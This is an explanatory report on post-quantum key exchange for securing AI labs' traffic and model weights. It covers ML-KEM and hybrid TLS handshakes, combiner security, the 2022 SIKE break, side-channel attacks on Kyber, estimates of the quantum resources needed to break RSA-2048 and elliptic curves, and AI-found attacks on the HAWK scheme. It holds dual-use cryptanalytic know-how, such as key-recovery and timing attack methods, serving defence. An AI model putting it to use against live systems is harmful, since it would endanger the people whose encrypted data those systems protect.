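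The comparison in the last step protects against an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts. Without it, the attacker could change a ciphertext slightly, see whether the recipient still decrypted it correctly, and learn a little about s each time. Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron (2026) note in *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* that a few thousand such attempts reveal the private key of some lattice schemes that lack this protection. In ML-KEM, an altered ciphertext produces a random-looking key that the attacker learns nothing from.

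A mathematical proof shows that breaking ML-KEM would require solving the polynomial version of learning with errors, if the hash functions behave like random functions. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard, or that factoring or the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography is. The proof is also asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the numbers grow and does not give a security level for k = 3. NIST estimated the security levels from the best attacks known at the time, and it plans to re-evaluate the standard every five years. In an evaluation for Japan's cryptography review programme, Espitau, Katsumata and colleagues (2026), in *CRYPTREC*, likewise examine the proofs, the cost of known attacks and the safety of implementations separately.

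### A hybrid handshake, step by step

TLS 1.3 is the current version of the protocol that secures web connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published three hybrids for it in August 2026. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, by Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues, defines all three and describes one, X25519MLKEM768, as widely deployed.

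Suppose a lab's storage site opens a TLS connection to a serving site in order to send it a model's weights:

1. The storage site creates a fresh ML-KEM-768 key pair and a fresh X25519 secret. It sends the ML-KEM public key (1,184 bytes) and its X25519 point (32 bytes), or 1,216 bytes in all. With X25519 alone, it would send 32.
2. The serving site checks that the public key is well formed and runs encapsulation, which gives it a 32-byte secret K₁ and a ciphertext. It also picks its own X25519 secret and computes the shared X25519 value K₂, another 32 bytes. It replies with the ciphertext (1,088 bytes) and its own X25519 point (32 bytes), or 1,120 bytes in all.
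3. The storage site decapsulates the ciphertext to get K₁ and uses the point to compute K₂.
4. Both sites write the two secrets one after the other, K₁ ‖ K₂, which gives 64 bytes.
5. Both sites put the 64 bytes through the standard TLS key schedule, a chain of hash computations:

handshake secret = Extract(earlier secret, K₁ ‖ K₂)

handshake keys = Derive(handshake secret, label, hash of the messages so far)

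The handshake keys encrypt the rest of the handshake, in which the serving site signs the exchange to prove its identity. One more round of the same procedure turns the handshake secret into a main secret, and the main secret into the keys that AES uses to encrypt the weights.

The ML-KEM secret comes first in the 64 bytes, although X25519 comes first in the name. NIST's rules on deriving keys from two secrets require the first secret to come from an approved method, and the software that computes it must be certified for US government use.

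The hybrid adds 2,272 bytes to the handshake, about a billionth of a 2.1 TB transfer, and needs no extra round of messages. The storage site's opening message may no longer fit in one network packet, which matters more to people on slow connections than to a lab.

Fallback is a more serious weakness. Stebila and colleagues want hybrid systems to keep working with older ones, so if one side doesn't support the hybrid and the other doesn't require it, the two agree on X25519 alone. A recording of that session will be readable once a CRQC exists. A lab that controls both ends of a link can configure them to refuse connections that don't use the hybrid. It should also make sure its software creates a new ML-KEM key for every session, because TLS allows keys to be reused and reuse weakens forward secrecy.

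### What the proofs about combiners cover

A combiner is a procedure that turns several secrets into one key. A good combiner keeps the key secret as long as at least one input stays secret, but some obvious combiners don't do this. Cryptographers test a combiner against an attacker who may send the recipient any ciphertexts except the recorded one and see the resulting keys. The attacker wins by telling the recorded session's key apart from random bits.

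Suppose the two sides simply combined their secrets by flipping bits: K = K₁ ⊕ K₂. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertexts c₁ and c₂ can make two of their own, c₁′ and c₂′, whose secrets K₁′ and K₂′ they know. Then they submit mixed pairs:

(c₁, c₂′) returns K₁ ⊕ K₂′, from which the attacker removes K₂′ to get K₁

(c₁′, c₂) returns K₁′ ⊕ K₂, from which the attacker removes K₁′ to get K₂

The attacker now has the key to the recorded session without breaking either exchange. Hashing the two secrets together prevents this, because the attacker can't remove a known secret from a hash.

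TLS 1.3 joins the secrets and hashes them. Stebila and colleagues explain that this matches a combiner that Nina Bindel and others analysed in 2019. Bindel's group proved that the result stays secure if either exchange does, assuming the hash function is a "dual-PRF". A PRF, or pseudorandom function, takes a key and an input and produces output that looks random to anyone without the key. In a dual-PRF, either value can serve as the key, so one unknown secret is enough to make the output unpredictable.

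The proof also requires each secret to have a fixed length. If lengths could vary, the secrets 12 and 3 would join into the same string as 1 and 23. Longer secrets also take longer to hash, and the Lucky Thirteen and Raccoon attacks on TLS extracted information from such timing differences. X25519 and ML-KEM-768 always produce 32-byte secrets, so the hybrid meets this requirement.

#### Why X-Wing hashes more than the two secrets

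X25519 ignores one of the 256 bits in the point that each side sends, so an attacker who flips that bit gets a different message that leads to the same shared secret. If a combiner hashed only the two secrets, the altered message would produce the same key as the original session, and an attacker in the test above would win by submitting it.

TLS avoids the problem because it mixes a hash of all the messages into the session keys, so flipping the bit changes the keys. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that the security analysis depends crucially on this hash, and that combining secrets the same way in another protocol may not be safe. NIST also warns that a combination containing ML-KEM may lack the protection against altered ciphertexts that ML-KEM has on its own.

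X-Wing, which Manuel Barbosa, Deirdre Connolly and colleagues published in 2024, is a hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 for use outside TLS, for example to encrypt a file. It has to be safe without a record of messages, so it hashes the relevant part itself:

K = SHA3-256(K₁ ‖ K₂ ‖ sender's X25519 point ‖ recipient's X25519 public key ‖ label)

The hash input leaves out the 1,088-byte ML-KEM ciphertext. ML-KEM already re-encrypts and compares every ciphertext, so an altered ciphertext gives an unrelated secret. That check relies on hash functions and still works if someone solves the lattice problem. Leaving the ciphertext out makes the hash faster, because the remaining 134 bytes fit into a single step of SHA3-256.

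The X-Wing paper proves that X-Wing is secure against quantum attackers if ML-KEM-768 is. It also proves that X-Wing remains secure against ordinary computers even if ML-KEM-768 is broken, provided that X25519 is secure and the hash function behaves like a random one. X-Wing leaves the ML-KEM ciphertext out of its hash, and the proof that this is safe depends on how ML-KEM works, so a designer who used another KEM would need a new argument. *Hybrid PQ/T Key Encapsulation Mechanisms*, a draft specification, sets out generic constructions for such cases.

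### How SIKE fell in 2022

SIKE was a KEM based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. It had some of the smallest public keys of any post-quantum candidate, at 330 bytes for its smallest version. The design dated from 2011, and on 5 July 2022 NIST advanced it to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum standards.

On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered the private key of that smallest version in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Breaking the strongest version took less than a day. SIKE's public keys included the images of certain points under the secret map, because the two parties needed these images to arrive at the same secret. Castryck and Decru used a theorem from 1997 to recover the secret map from those extra points, a connection that specialists had missed in 11 years of studying the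 design.

Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, in a hybrid with X25519. Anyone who recorded that traffic can now compute the SIKE secret of each session, but still can't derive the session key without the X25519 secret. If the companies had used SIKE alone, an ordinary computer could decrypt those recordings today. With the hybrid, users lost only the post-quantum protection and were as secure as they would have been with X25519 alone.

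The break of SIKE is little direct evidence about lattices, because the attack exploited information that ML-KEM doesn't publish, and lattice problems have been studied more. But the break shows that a KEM can pass several years of expert review in a public competition and then be broken on an ordinary computer within a month.

### What each kind of failure does to recorded traffic

The table shows whether someone who has recorded a session could read it after different failures.

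| Failure | X25519 alone | ML-KEM alone | Hybrid of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves broken by a CRQC | Readable | Secret | Secret |
| Lattices broken on ordinary computers | Secret until a CRQC exists | Readable | Secret until a CRQC exists |
| Both broken | Readable | Readable | Readable |
| Software leaks the ML-KEM secret | Not affected | Readable | Secret until a CRQC exists |
| Software leaks the X25519 secret | Readable | Not affected | Secret |
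| Random numbers for both parts are predictable | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Implementation failures like those in the lower half have happened in practice. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) describes an attack by Elena Dubrova and two colleagues on a device running Kyber, the design from which NIST derived ML-KEM. They measured the power the device drew and trained a neural network to infer secret data from the measurements. The attack worked even though the device used masking, a defence that splits each secret into random shares and computes with them separately. A 2023 news report said that AI had cracked Kyber, but the attack defeated this implementation without breaking the underlying mathematics.

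An attacker needs to be close to the machine to take such measurements, and a lab's data centre has guards. Many power attacks also combine measurements from repeated use of one key, whereas TLS software normally creates a new ML-KEM key for every session. But some attacks need only one measurement. Mothukuri and Parizi cite such an attack from 2025 that targets Kyber's key generation, which runs in each session.

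Timing is easier to observe from a distance. In 2023 researchers found that several Kyber programs, including the designers' reference code, divided secret values by 3,329. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The researchers timed the operation on small Arm processors and recovered complete keys within minutes or hours. Developers have since replaced the divisions with operations that always take the same time. An attacker who had used this flaw against a hybrid would still have had to break X25519.

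A hybrid doesn't help when both parts depend on the same faulty component. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe how this could happen with a machine's random number generator. A passive eavesdropper with a CRQC can compute the secret numbers behind a recorded X25519 exchange, which come directly from the generator. If the generator is poorly designed, that output may reveal its internal state and with it the randomness that ML-KEM used in the same handshake. The attacker could then read the session without solving any lattice problem. A bug that exposes the server's whole memory would also defeat a hybrid, since both secrets are stored there.

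### Why long-lived secrets need more than X25519 and ML-KEM

Let T₁ be the date when someone can first break X25519 and T₂ the date when someone can first break ML-KEM. A recorded hybrid session becomes readable at the later of the two:

readable from max(T₁, T₂)

Once a CRQC exists, T₁ has passed, and the secrecy of every recorded hybrid session depends on ML-KEM alone. If exposing a user's conversation would still do harm in 30 years, X25519 may protect the recording for only part of that time.

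X25519 gives even less protection if the attack on lattices is a quantum attack, because a machine able to run it could probably break X25519 as well. The attack on structured lattices that Anthropic reported in November 2026 is a quantum attack, though CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that running it would take far more resources than is practical.

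Adding another KEM changes the date to max(T₁, T₂, T₃). This helps most if the new KEM is unlikely to fail for the same reason as ML-KEM. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these two KEMs has a 5% chance of failing while a recording is still sensitive. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If any discovery that breaks one also breaks the other, that chance stays at 5%.

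The candidates differ in mathematics and in size. The figures are for versions with roughly the strength of ML-KEM-768.

| KEM | What it relies on | Public key | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-768 | Structured lattices | 1.2 KB | 1.1 KB |
| HQC | Error-correcting codes with a repeating structure | 4.5 KB | 9 KB |
| FrodoKEM | Unstructured lattices | 16 KB | 16 KB |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes disguised as random ones | 524 KB | 0.2 KB |

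Error-correcting codes add redundancy to data so that a receiver can repair transmission errors. In a code-based KEM, the sender introduces errors on purpose, and only the holder of the private key can remove them efficiently. Robert McEliece proposed the idea behind Classic McEliece in 1978, so it has had almost as much scrutiny as RSA. NIST chose HQC in March 2025 as a backup for ML-KEM because it wanted a KEM that doesn't rely on lattices, and planned to finish the standard in 2027.

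FrodoKEM protects against a narrower range of possible attacks on ML-KEM. It uses learning with errors in its original form, without polynomials, so an attack that exploits ML-KEM's extra algebraic structure wouldn't work on FrodoKEM. But a general method for solving noisy equations could break both, and HQC and Classic McEliece offer better protection against that.

Classic McEliece's public keys are too large for a TLS handshake. TLS limits each side's contribution to the key exchange to 65,535 bytes, and the smallest Classic McEliece public key is 261,120 bytes. A lab could still use Classic McEliece to protect its weights by encrypting the file with a key agreed through it, then sending the encrypted file over a hybrid TLS connection. The public key's size wouldn't matter in that case, because a 524 KB key is about one four-millionth the size of a 2.1 TB file.

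User logs are harder to protect because they arrive in millions of short connections from customers' browsers and programs, and a lab can use only the methods that this software supports. The hybrid framework for TLS allows more than two parts, but all three hybrids that Kwiatkowski and colleagues define have two. Josefsson's draft *Chempat* defines more hybrids, each of which pairs one elliptic curve with Classic McEliece or one of two lattice schemes, ML-KEM and Streamlined NTRU Prime. When the lab later copies the same conversations between its own sites, it can add more protection because it chooses the software at both ends. It could also mix in a pre-shared key, which involves no public-key mathematics.

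### The dispute over ML-KEM alone

The dispute is about whether to keep X25519 once ML-KEM is in place. Hardly anyone involved defends using X25519 alone for data that must stay secret for a long time.

The NSA's rules for US national security systems, known as CNSA 2.0, call for ML-KEM-1024 and do not require a hybrid. The agency says it has confidence in the algorithm and argues that hybrids add complexity, make products from different suppliers less likely to work together, and require a second migration later to remove the elliptic curves. It accepts hybrids where a protocol or product requires them. NIST, which sets rules for the rest of the federal government, permits either approach.

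Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommends using post-quantum key exchange only together with an established method. It has recommended FrodoKEM and Classic McEliece since 2020 and added ML-KEM later. The French agency ANSSI also wants hybrids for now, because it considers the new algorithms and their implementations less mature. It has said it may accept post-quantum key exchange on its own after about 2030. The agencies disagree more about when to drop elliptic curves than about whether to drop them.

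At the IETF, the argument concerns a separate proposal to let TLS use ML-KEM alone, which the group responsible for TLS took up in 2025 over the objections of Daniel J. Bernstein and others. Supporters pointed to customers who have to follow the NSA's rules and to devices too small to carry code for both methods. Bernstein argued that dropping X25519 saves almost nothing and removes the protection it would provide if ML-KEM were broken. He also argued that the NSA's preference is a reason for suspicion, because the agency had earlier promoted Dual EC, a random number generator widely believed to contain a backdoor. Nobody has produced evidence that the NSA knows of a weakness in ML-KEM, and the agency requires ML-KEM for protecting American secrets. Bernstein has a stake in the outcome because he designed X25519 and co-designed Classic McEliece.

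The group could not agree even on which hybrids to mark as recommended, according to the approval notice from the IESG, the IETF's steering group. The published document marks only X25519MLKEM768.

A lab risks more by dropping X25519 than by keeping it. If it uses ML-KEM alone and somebody finds an attack on ML-KEM that runs on ordinary computers, every session recorded since the change becomes readable immediately, without a CRQC. Keeping X25519 adds only 64 bytes per handshake, which are unnecessary if ML-KEM turns out to be sound. The case for ML-KEM alone is strongest for equipment that stays in use for decades and needs expensive certification, because every additional algorithm means more code to check. X25519 also adds nothing to sessions that begin after a CRQC exists.

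How likely such an attack is remains a matter of judgement, but the sudden break of SIKE and the timing flaws in Kyber programs are reasons not to treat the risk as negligible. CIRG encourages hybrids built on different mathematics. AI labs have fewer reasons than most organisations to avoid hybrids. They control both ends of their most sensitive links, so compatibility is a minor concern, and their servers already contain code for elliptic curves. A lab that wants both ML-KEM-1024 and an elliptic-curve layer can use SecP384r1MLKEM1024, one of the three hybrids in the new standard. It sends 1,665 bytes in each direction.

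## Estimates of when quantum computers could break today's key exchange

Nobody knows when someone will build a CRQC, but researchers can calculate how large it would have to be and compare that with existing quantum computers. The estimated number of qubits needed to break a standard RSA key fell from 20 million in 2019 to under a million in 2025. Estimates from 2026 are much lower, mostly because they assume different hardware.

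### How researchers calculate the size of the machine

A physical qubit is a single circuit, atom or ion that holds one quantum bit. Good ones fail about once in a thousand operations, far too often for a calculation with billions of steps. Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them constantly, so the machine can correct errors before they build up.

An estimate starts with the number of logical qubits, which is the memory the algorithm needs, and the number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1. These gates account for most of the running time because the machine must prepare a quantum state called a magic state for each one.

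In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, Gidney (2025) calculates what it would take to break RSA-2048, the common version of RSA in which the attacker must factor a 2,048-bit number. He uses the surface code, an error-correction method that stores each logical qubit in a square patch of physical qubits. A patch of "distance" d takes 2(d + 1)² physical qubits, and logical errors become exponentially rarer as d grows.

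1. **Count the logical resources.** The attack needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, divided among about nine runs.
2. **Set an error limit.** A run lasts about 12 hours, uses fewer than 1,600 logical qubits including workspace, and checks each of them a million times a second. That gives 1,600 × 12 × 3,600 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹³ chances for a logical error. If each has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a run has a 93% chance of finishing without one.
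3. **Choose the patch size.** If physical operations fail 0.1% of the time, a distance of 25 meets the limit. Each logical qubit then takes 2 × 26² = 1,352 physical ones. Idle qubits can share extra checks and need only 430 each.
4. **Add up the qubits:**

   1,280 idle qubits × 430 = 550,400

   131 active qubits × 1,352 = 177,112

   126 patches of workspace × 1,352 = 170,352

   Total = 897,864 physical qubits

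5. **Add up the time.** An addition or a table lookup takes up to 2 milliseconds, which comes to 12 hours per run. With 9.2 runs on average, plus repeats of failed ones, the attack takes just under five days.

Gidney rounds these figures up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack.

### The estimates for RSA-2048

In 2012, researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a billion physical qubits, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) reduced the estimate to 20 million. Gidney lowered it again in 2025, entirely through better methods. He kept the 2019 hardware assumptions of superconducting qubits on a flat grid, each linked to its four neighbours, with the same speed and error rate. His circuit never holds a full 2,048-bit result in quantum memory. It works with about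 21,000 small prime numbers one after another and adds up only the leading 33 bits of the answer. It is slower than the 2019 design and uses more than twice as many Toffoli gates.

Gidney saw no way to reach 100,000 qubits without changing the hardware assumptions. Three groups have since changed them.

A team in Sydney proposed a design called Pinnacle, which would break RSA-2048 in nearly a month with fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, object that each qubit would need links to ten others and that the design lacks an efficient decoder, the program that works out which errors have occurred. They consider a flat grid of half a million qubits a more feasible engineering goal. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, the computer scientist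 Scott Aaronson called the claim plausible but had not verified it.

The company Oratomic, with Caltech and UC Berkeley, estimated that a neutral-atom machine would need 102,000 qubits and three months, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin’s cryptography*. A smaller, slower version would need only around 10,000 qubits, as Sharma and Lau note in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026). Lasers can move the atoms during the calculation, which allows more compact error correction. A large language model helped the team find a code that needs four atoms per logical qubit, compared with 12 for an earlier one, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

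In October 2026, the French company Alice & Bob estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that a quantum computer with 22,593 qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. A cat qubit stores its state in the photons of an oscillator, in a way that makes bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, very rare. The company assumed one bit flip per qubit every 100 years, but the longest average time between flips it has reported is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. Even at one flip an hour, though, the estimate only doubles, to about 45,000 qubits.

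Both companies have a commercial interest in these results. Alice & Bob markets cat qubits, and all nine people who wrote the neutral-atom paper own shares in Oratomic. Their figures also don't continue the trend from 2019 to 2025. As CHIP.pl's *Szyfrowanie bankowe może paść w 90 minut?* (2026) points out, they compare different designs rather than successive generations of one machine.

### Why X25519 is an easier target than RSA-2048

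Most news reports give estimates for breaking RSA-2048, but X25519, an elliptic-curve scheme, protects most recorded web traffic. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a quantum computer needs less arithmetic to break them.

Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, designed two circuits for breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. One needs 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other 1,450 and 70 million. That is 70 to 90 times fewer gates than Gidney's RSA attack. On the same kind of superconducting hardware, they estimate fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The running time follows from an assumed 15 microseconds per gate:

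70 million × 15 µs ≈ 18 minutes

90 million × 15 µs ≈ 23 minutes

They calculated this for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, and say that similar curves would take about as long to break. The curve behind X25519 is almost the same size, so breaking it should require similar resources, though they did not calculate this separately.

The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size that correctly adds points on the curve for 9,000 random inputs. It doesn't cover the conversion to physical qubits, which depends on ordinary engineering assumptions.

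Other groups have estimated what the elliptic-curve attack would require on other hardware. A September 2026 paper cited in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) estimates that it would take 26 days with 20,000 trapped ions.

| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, four links per qubit |
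| | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| | Pinnacle, 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Superconducting, ten links per qubit |
| | Oratomic, 2026 | 102,000 | 3 months | Movable neutral atoms |
| | Oratomic's smallest version, 2026 | Around 10,000 | Longer | Movable neutral atoms |
| | Alice & Bob, 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with a bit flip every 100 years |
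| 256-bit elliptic curve | Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting, four links per qubit |
| | Oratomic, 2026 | 26,000 | 10 days | Movable neutral atoms |
| | Trapped-ion paper, 2026 | 20,000 | 26 days | Trapped ions |
| | Alice & Bob, 2026 | 29,588 | 62 minutes | Cat qubits |

Each row describes a machine that would be large enough if it worked as assumed. No row is a lower limit, because someone may find a more efficient method, and a government that found one might not announce it.

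Quantum computers built from neutral atoms or ions run 100 to 1,000 times more slowly than those built from superconducting circuits. Stealing bitcoins during a payment requires the faster kind. An attacker who has recorded encrypted traffic can wait for a slower machine, but its speed limits how many recordings they can decrypt. A fast machine that takes 18 to 23 minutes per key could break roughly 23,000 to 29,000 X25519 handshakes a year, while a slow one that takes 26 days per key could break 14. The slow machine could decrypt a transfer of model weights that used a single connection, but hardly any of the millions of short sessions in which users talk to a chatbot.

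An attacker with many recordings can reuse some of the work across them. Babbush and colleagues cite an earlier design by Daniel Litinski that needs about 200 million Toffoli gates to break one key but only 50 million per key when it attacks several together. Old RSA web sessions without forward secrecy take even less work to decrypt, because the attacker needs to factor only one key per server.

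### Savings found with AI

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to redesign Gidney's circuit and make the RSA attack more efficient. Their paper, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, appeared on 23 November 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Gidney's circuit performs a separate series of table lookups for each small prime, although the lookups for all the primes use the same addresses. The new circuit fetches the entries for up to 24 primes at once. This saves gates but takes more memory, because the machine has to hold a running total for every prime in the batch.

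| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Gidney's published version | 1,435 | 6.39 billion |
| Li and colleagues, one prime per lookup | 1,306 | 6.29 billion |
| Two primes per lookup | 1,359 | 4.58 billion |
| 22 primes per lookup | 2,433 | 0.98 billion |

The circuit with fewer than a billion gates needs about a thousand more logical qubits than Gidney's. Even at his most compact rate of 430 physical qubits per logical qubit, that would add about 430,000 physical qubits. The version with 1,359 logical qubits is more useful to an attacker short of qubits, but it saves only 28% of the gates. Li and colleagues give no physical qubit count or running time. They also acknowledge that their large batches need nearly 90 simpler two-qubit operations for every Toffoli gate, compared with about 13 in their smallest circuit, so the running time may fall less than the gate count.

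The same month, Sharma and Lau independently published a similar method that uses batches of up to eight primes. They calculated that large batches would speed up a surface-code machine but slow down a compact neutral-atom one.

The AI's work is easier to trust than many claims of this kind because others can check it. Li and colleagues published their compiler and checking tools, and tested six of the circuits gate by gate for every prime. Some registers could overflow about once in ten billion cases, too rarely for random tests to catch, so the team calculated upper limits on that probability.

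None of this changes the quantum resources needed to break X25519, but a public contest has reduced those needed for one part of the attack. ECDSA.Fail, which began on 30 May 2026, invited people to improve the circuit that adds two points on Bitcoin's curve, a step that a full attack repeats many times. The score was the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. In about two months the best score fell 86%, from 10.75 billion to 1.496 billion, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). The new score is less than half of Google's figure, though the organisers warn that Google counted resources differently and that the contest circuits leave out error correction.

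By October the contest had produced a circuit with 893 logical qubits that stayed within Google's gate limit. Ivezic (2026), in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*, examines a claim that this circuit would reduce the number of physical qubits needed by 25%. A saving in logical qubits doesn't necessarily reduce physical qubits by the same percentage. In Gidney's RSA estimate, for example, 19% of the physical qubits are workspace, which the machine needs however much data it stores.

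### What existing machines can do

Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 superconducting qubits. In tests, larger patches of the surface code made fewer errors than smaller ones. This mattered because engineers had worried that adding qubits would create errors faster than the code could remove them. But the whole chip has room for only about one well-protected logical qubit, and breaking X25519 takes around 1,200 logical qubits.

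The largest array of atoms, at Caltech, has 6,100 qubits, almost a quarter of the 26,000 in Oratomic's elliptic-curve estimate, but it is not a computer that could run the attack. Trapped ions have the lowest error rates. Mothukuri and Parizi cite experiments with fewer than two errors in 10 million operations on single ions and fewer than one in 10,000 on pairs. No publicly known machine combines such low error rates with tens of thousands of qubits and can run for days.

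Quantum computers have run Shor's algorithm only on tiny numbers such as 15 and 21. In April 2026, Alvy's *Avances en el descifrado con hardware público de claves de criptografía* reported that someone had broken toy elliptic-curve keys on publicly available quantum hardware. Ordinary computers are still far ahead at factoring. In September 2026, an engineer used graphics processors to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit number, at an estimated cost of $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. This doesn't endanger RSA-2048, because the ordinary method becomes much slower as numbers get longer.

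### Engineering obstacles and falling estimates

Sceptics point out that quantum computing has missed its targets for two decades. Mothukuri and Parizi list cooling, control electronics and links between modules among the problems that could cause further delays. Jacobs adds in *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected* that Gidney's machine would have to run for five days without interruption. This overstates the difficulty a little, because the five days consist of separate 12-hour runs and a fault would spoil only the run in which it occurred. However, nobody has yet kept a thousand logical qubits working for even a minute.

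Some low estimates have also been wrong. In late 2022 a Chinese team suggested that 372 physical qubits might be enough to break RSA-2048. Dark Reading's *Quantum Decryption Breakthrough?* reports that specialists rejected the claim because the method relied on optimisation techniques that nobody had shown to work for large numbers. Aaronson rejected it too. The estimates in the table instead use Shor's algorithm, whose behaviour on large numbers mathematicians understand well, so their main uncertainty is the hardware.

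The reply to the sceptics is that better algorithms reduce the number of qubits needed, so the date could come sooner even if hardware improves no faster. Going from Willow's 105 qubits to 20 million would take about 17.5 doublings, while going to Gidney's 900,000 would take 13. If, purely for illustration, the largest reliable machines doubled in size every two years, his paper would have brought the date forward by about nine years.

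Eli Ben-Sasson, whose company StarkWare took part in ECDSA.Fail, argued that when the resources needed for an attack halve, every forecast has to get shorter too. He is right that forecasts should get shorter, but on the same illustrative assumption that qubit counts double every two years, halving the number of qubits needed saves only two years. Reducing the number of gates but not qubits saves less.

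This reply doesn't apply to estimates that fell because someone assumed better hardware. Building ten links per qubit may take engineers as long as making ten times as many simpler qubits. The savings must also run out at some point. Babbush and colleagues think the RSA attack may be closer to its limit than the elliptic-curve attack, which researchers have studied less. If so, the estimate for X25519 has more room to fall.

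### Roadmaps, surveys and forecasts

Manufacturers publish the most precise dates. IonQ, which builds trapped-ion machines, plans to reach 20,000 physical and 1,600 logical qubits by 2028. The newsletter In Bitcoin We Trust, which reported the plan in *The Quantum Clock Just Jumped Forward* (2026), doubts that IonQ will manage it. Jacobs reported in 2025 that Quantinuum was aiming for a fully error-corrected machine by 2029 and IBM for 100,000 qubits by 2033. These are business targets, and companies that need investors have reason to set ambitious ones.

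Even if IBM meets its target of 100,000 qubits, whether the machine can break X25519 will also depend on its error-correcting code. Mothukuri and Parizi assume 250 to 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, which would give the machine only 100 to 400 logical qubits, too few for the attack. With a code as compact as the one for neutral atoms, 100,000 physical qubits would be more than enough, but a superconducting machine would need many more links between its qubits to use such a code.

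The best-known survey comes from the Global Risk Institute in Canada, which regularly asks a few dozen quantum-computing specialists how likely a CRQC is within various periods. Mothukuri and Parizi report that experts in the 2024 survey gave a 34% chance by 2034, twice the 17% that experts had given in 2022. The experts choose from broad bands, such as below 30% or around 50%, so the average depends on which number is used for each band. The 34% figure uses the high end of each band, while using the low end gives 19% for the same answers. The rise since 2022 may be smaller than it looks if the two figures were calculated differently.

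The people in such surveys know the hardware best, but many of them help build it and may be too hopeful. The 2024 survey came before Gidney's 2025 estimate and all the 2026 estimates, so its 34% doesn't reflect them.

Opinions outside the survey have varied even more. In January 2023 the security company Kaspersky claimed that all experts expected a machine able to break RSA "no sooner than in around a few dozen decades", which the survey contradicts. Google, which has its own quantum computers, aims to move to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports phasing out vulnerable systems after that year because he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow.

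## What AI models have found in cryptanalysis

Recorded traffic could also become readable if someone finds a better attack on the mathematics behind its encryption, with or without a large quantum computer. AI models began to find such attacks in 2026. The published ones don't endanger any encryption in use, but on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed other, still secret discoveries that affect some encryption in use.

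### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. It was the only lattice scheme among the nine third-round candidates in NIST's competition, according to The Hacker News (2026), and no product used it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster way to recover HAWK's secret keys.

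A HAWK key is a 2 × 2 table of polynomials in a symbol ζ, each with n coefficients. The secret key B transforms a simple, regular lattice into one that looks irregular, and the public key describes the result. Anyone who can undo the transformation can sign as the owner. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem had used only one symmetry of the polynomials. The new attack uses another, which swaps ζ for −ζ and so flips the sign of every odd power:

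3 + 5ζ − 2ζ² becomes 3 − 5ζ − 2ζ²

The attack, which Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, describe in full, has three steps:

1. Write τ(B) for the secret key after the swap. The attacker wants V = B⁻¹τ(B), which measures how the swap changes the key. V depends on B, but it satisfies linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key alone. The solutions form a new lattice with n dimensions, half as many as HAWK's own 2n.
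2. V is one of the shortest vectors in the new lattice, so the attacker runs a standard search for short vectors.
3. V reveals a symmetry of the disguised lattice. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown how to get from such a symmetry to a working key, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one in HAWK.

The cost depends mainly on β, the number of dimensions in which the attacker has to search. A common rule of thumb puts it at 2^(0.292β) steps. For HAWK-256, a small version that the designers offered as a target and never proposed for use, β falls from 211 to 129:

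before: 0.292 × 211 ≈ 62, or 2⁶² steps

after: 0.292 × 129 ≈ 38, or 2³⁸ steps

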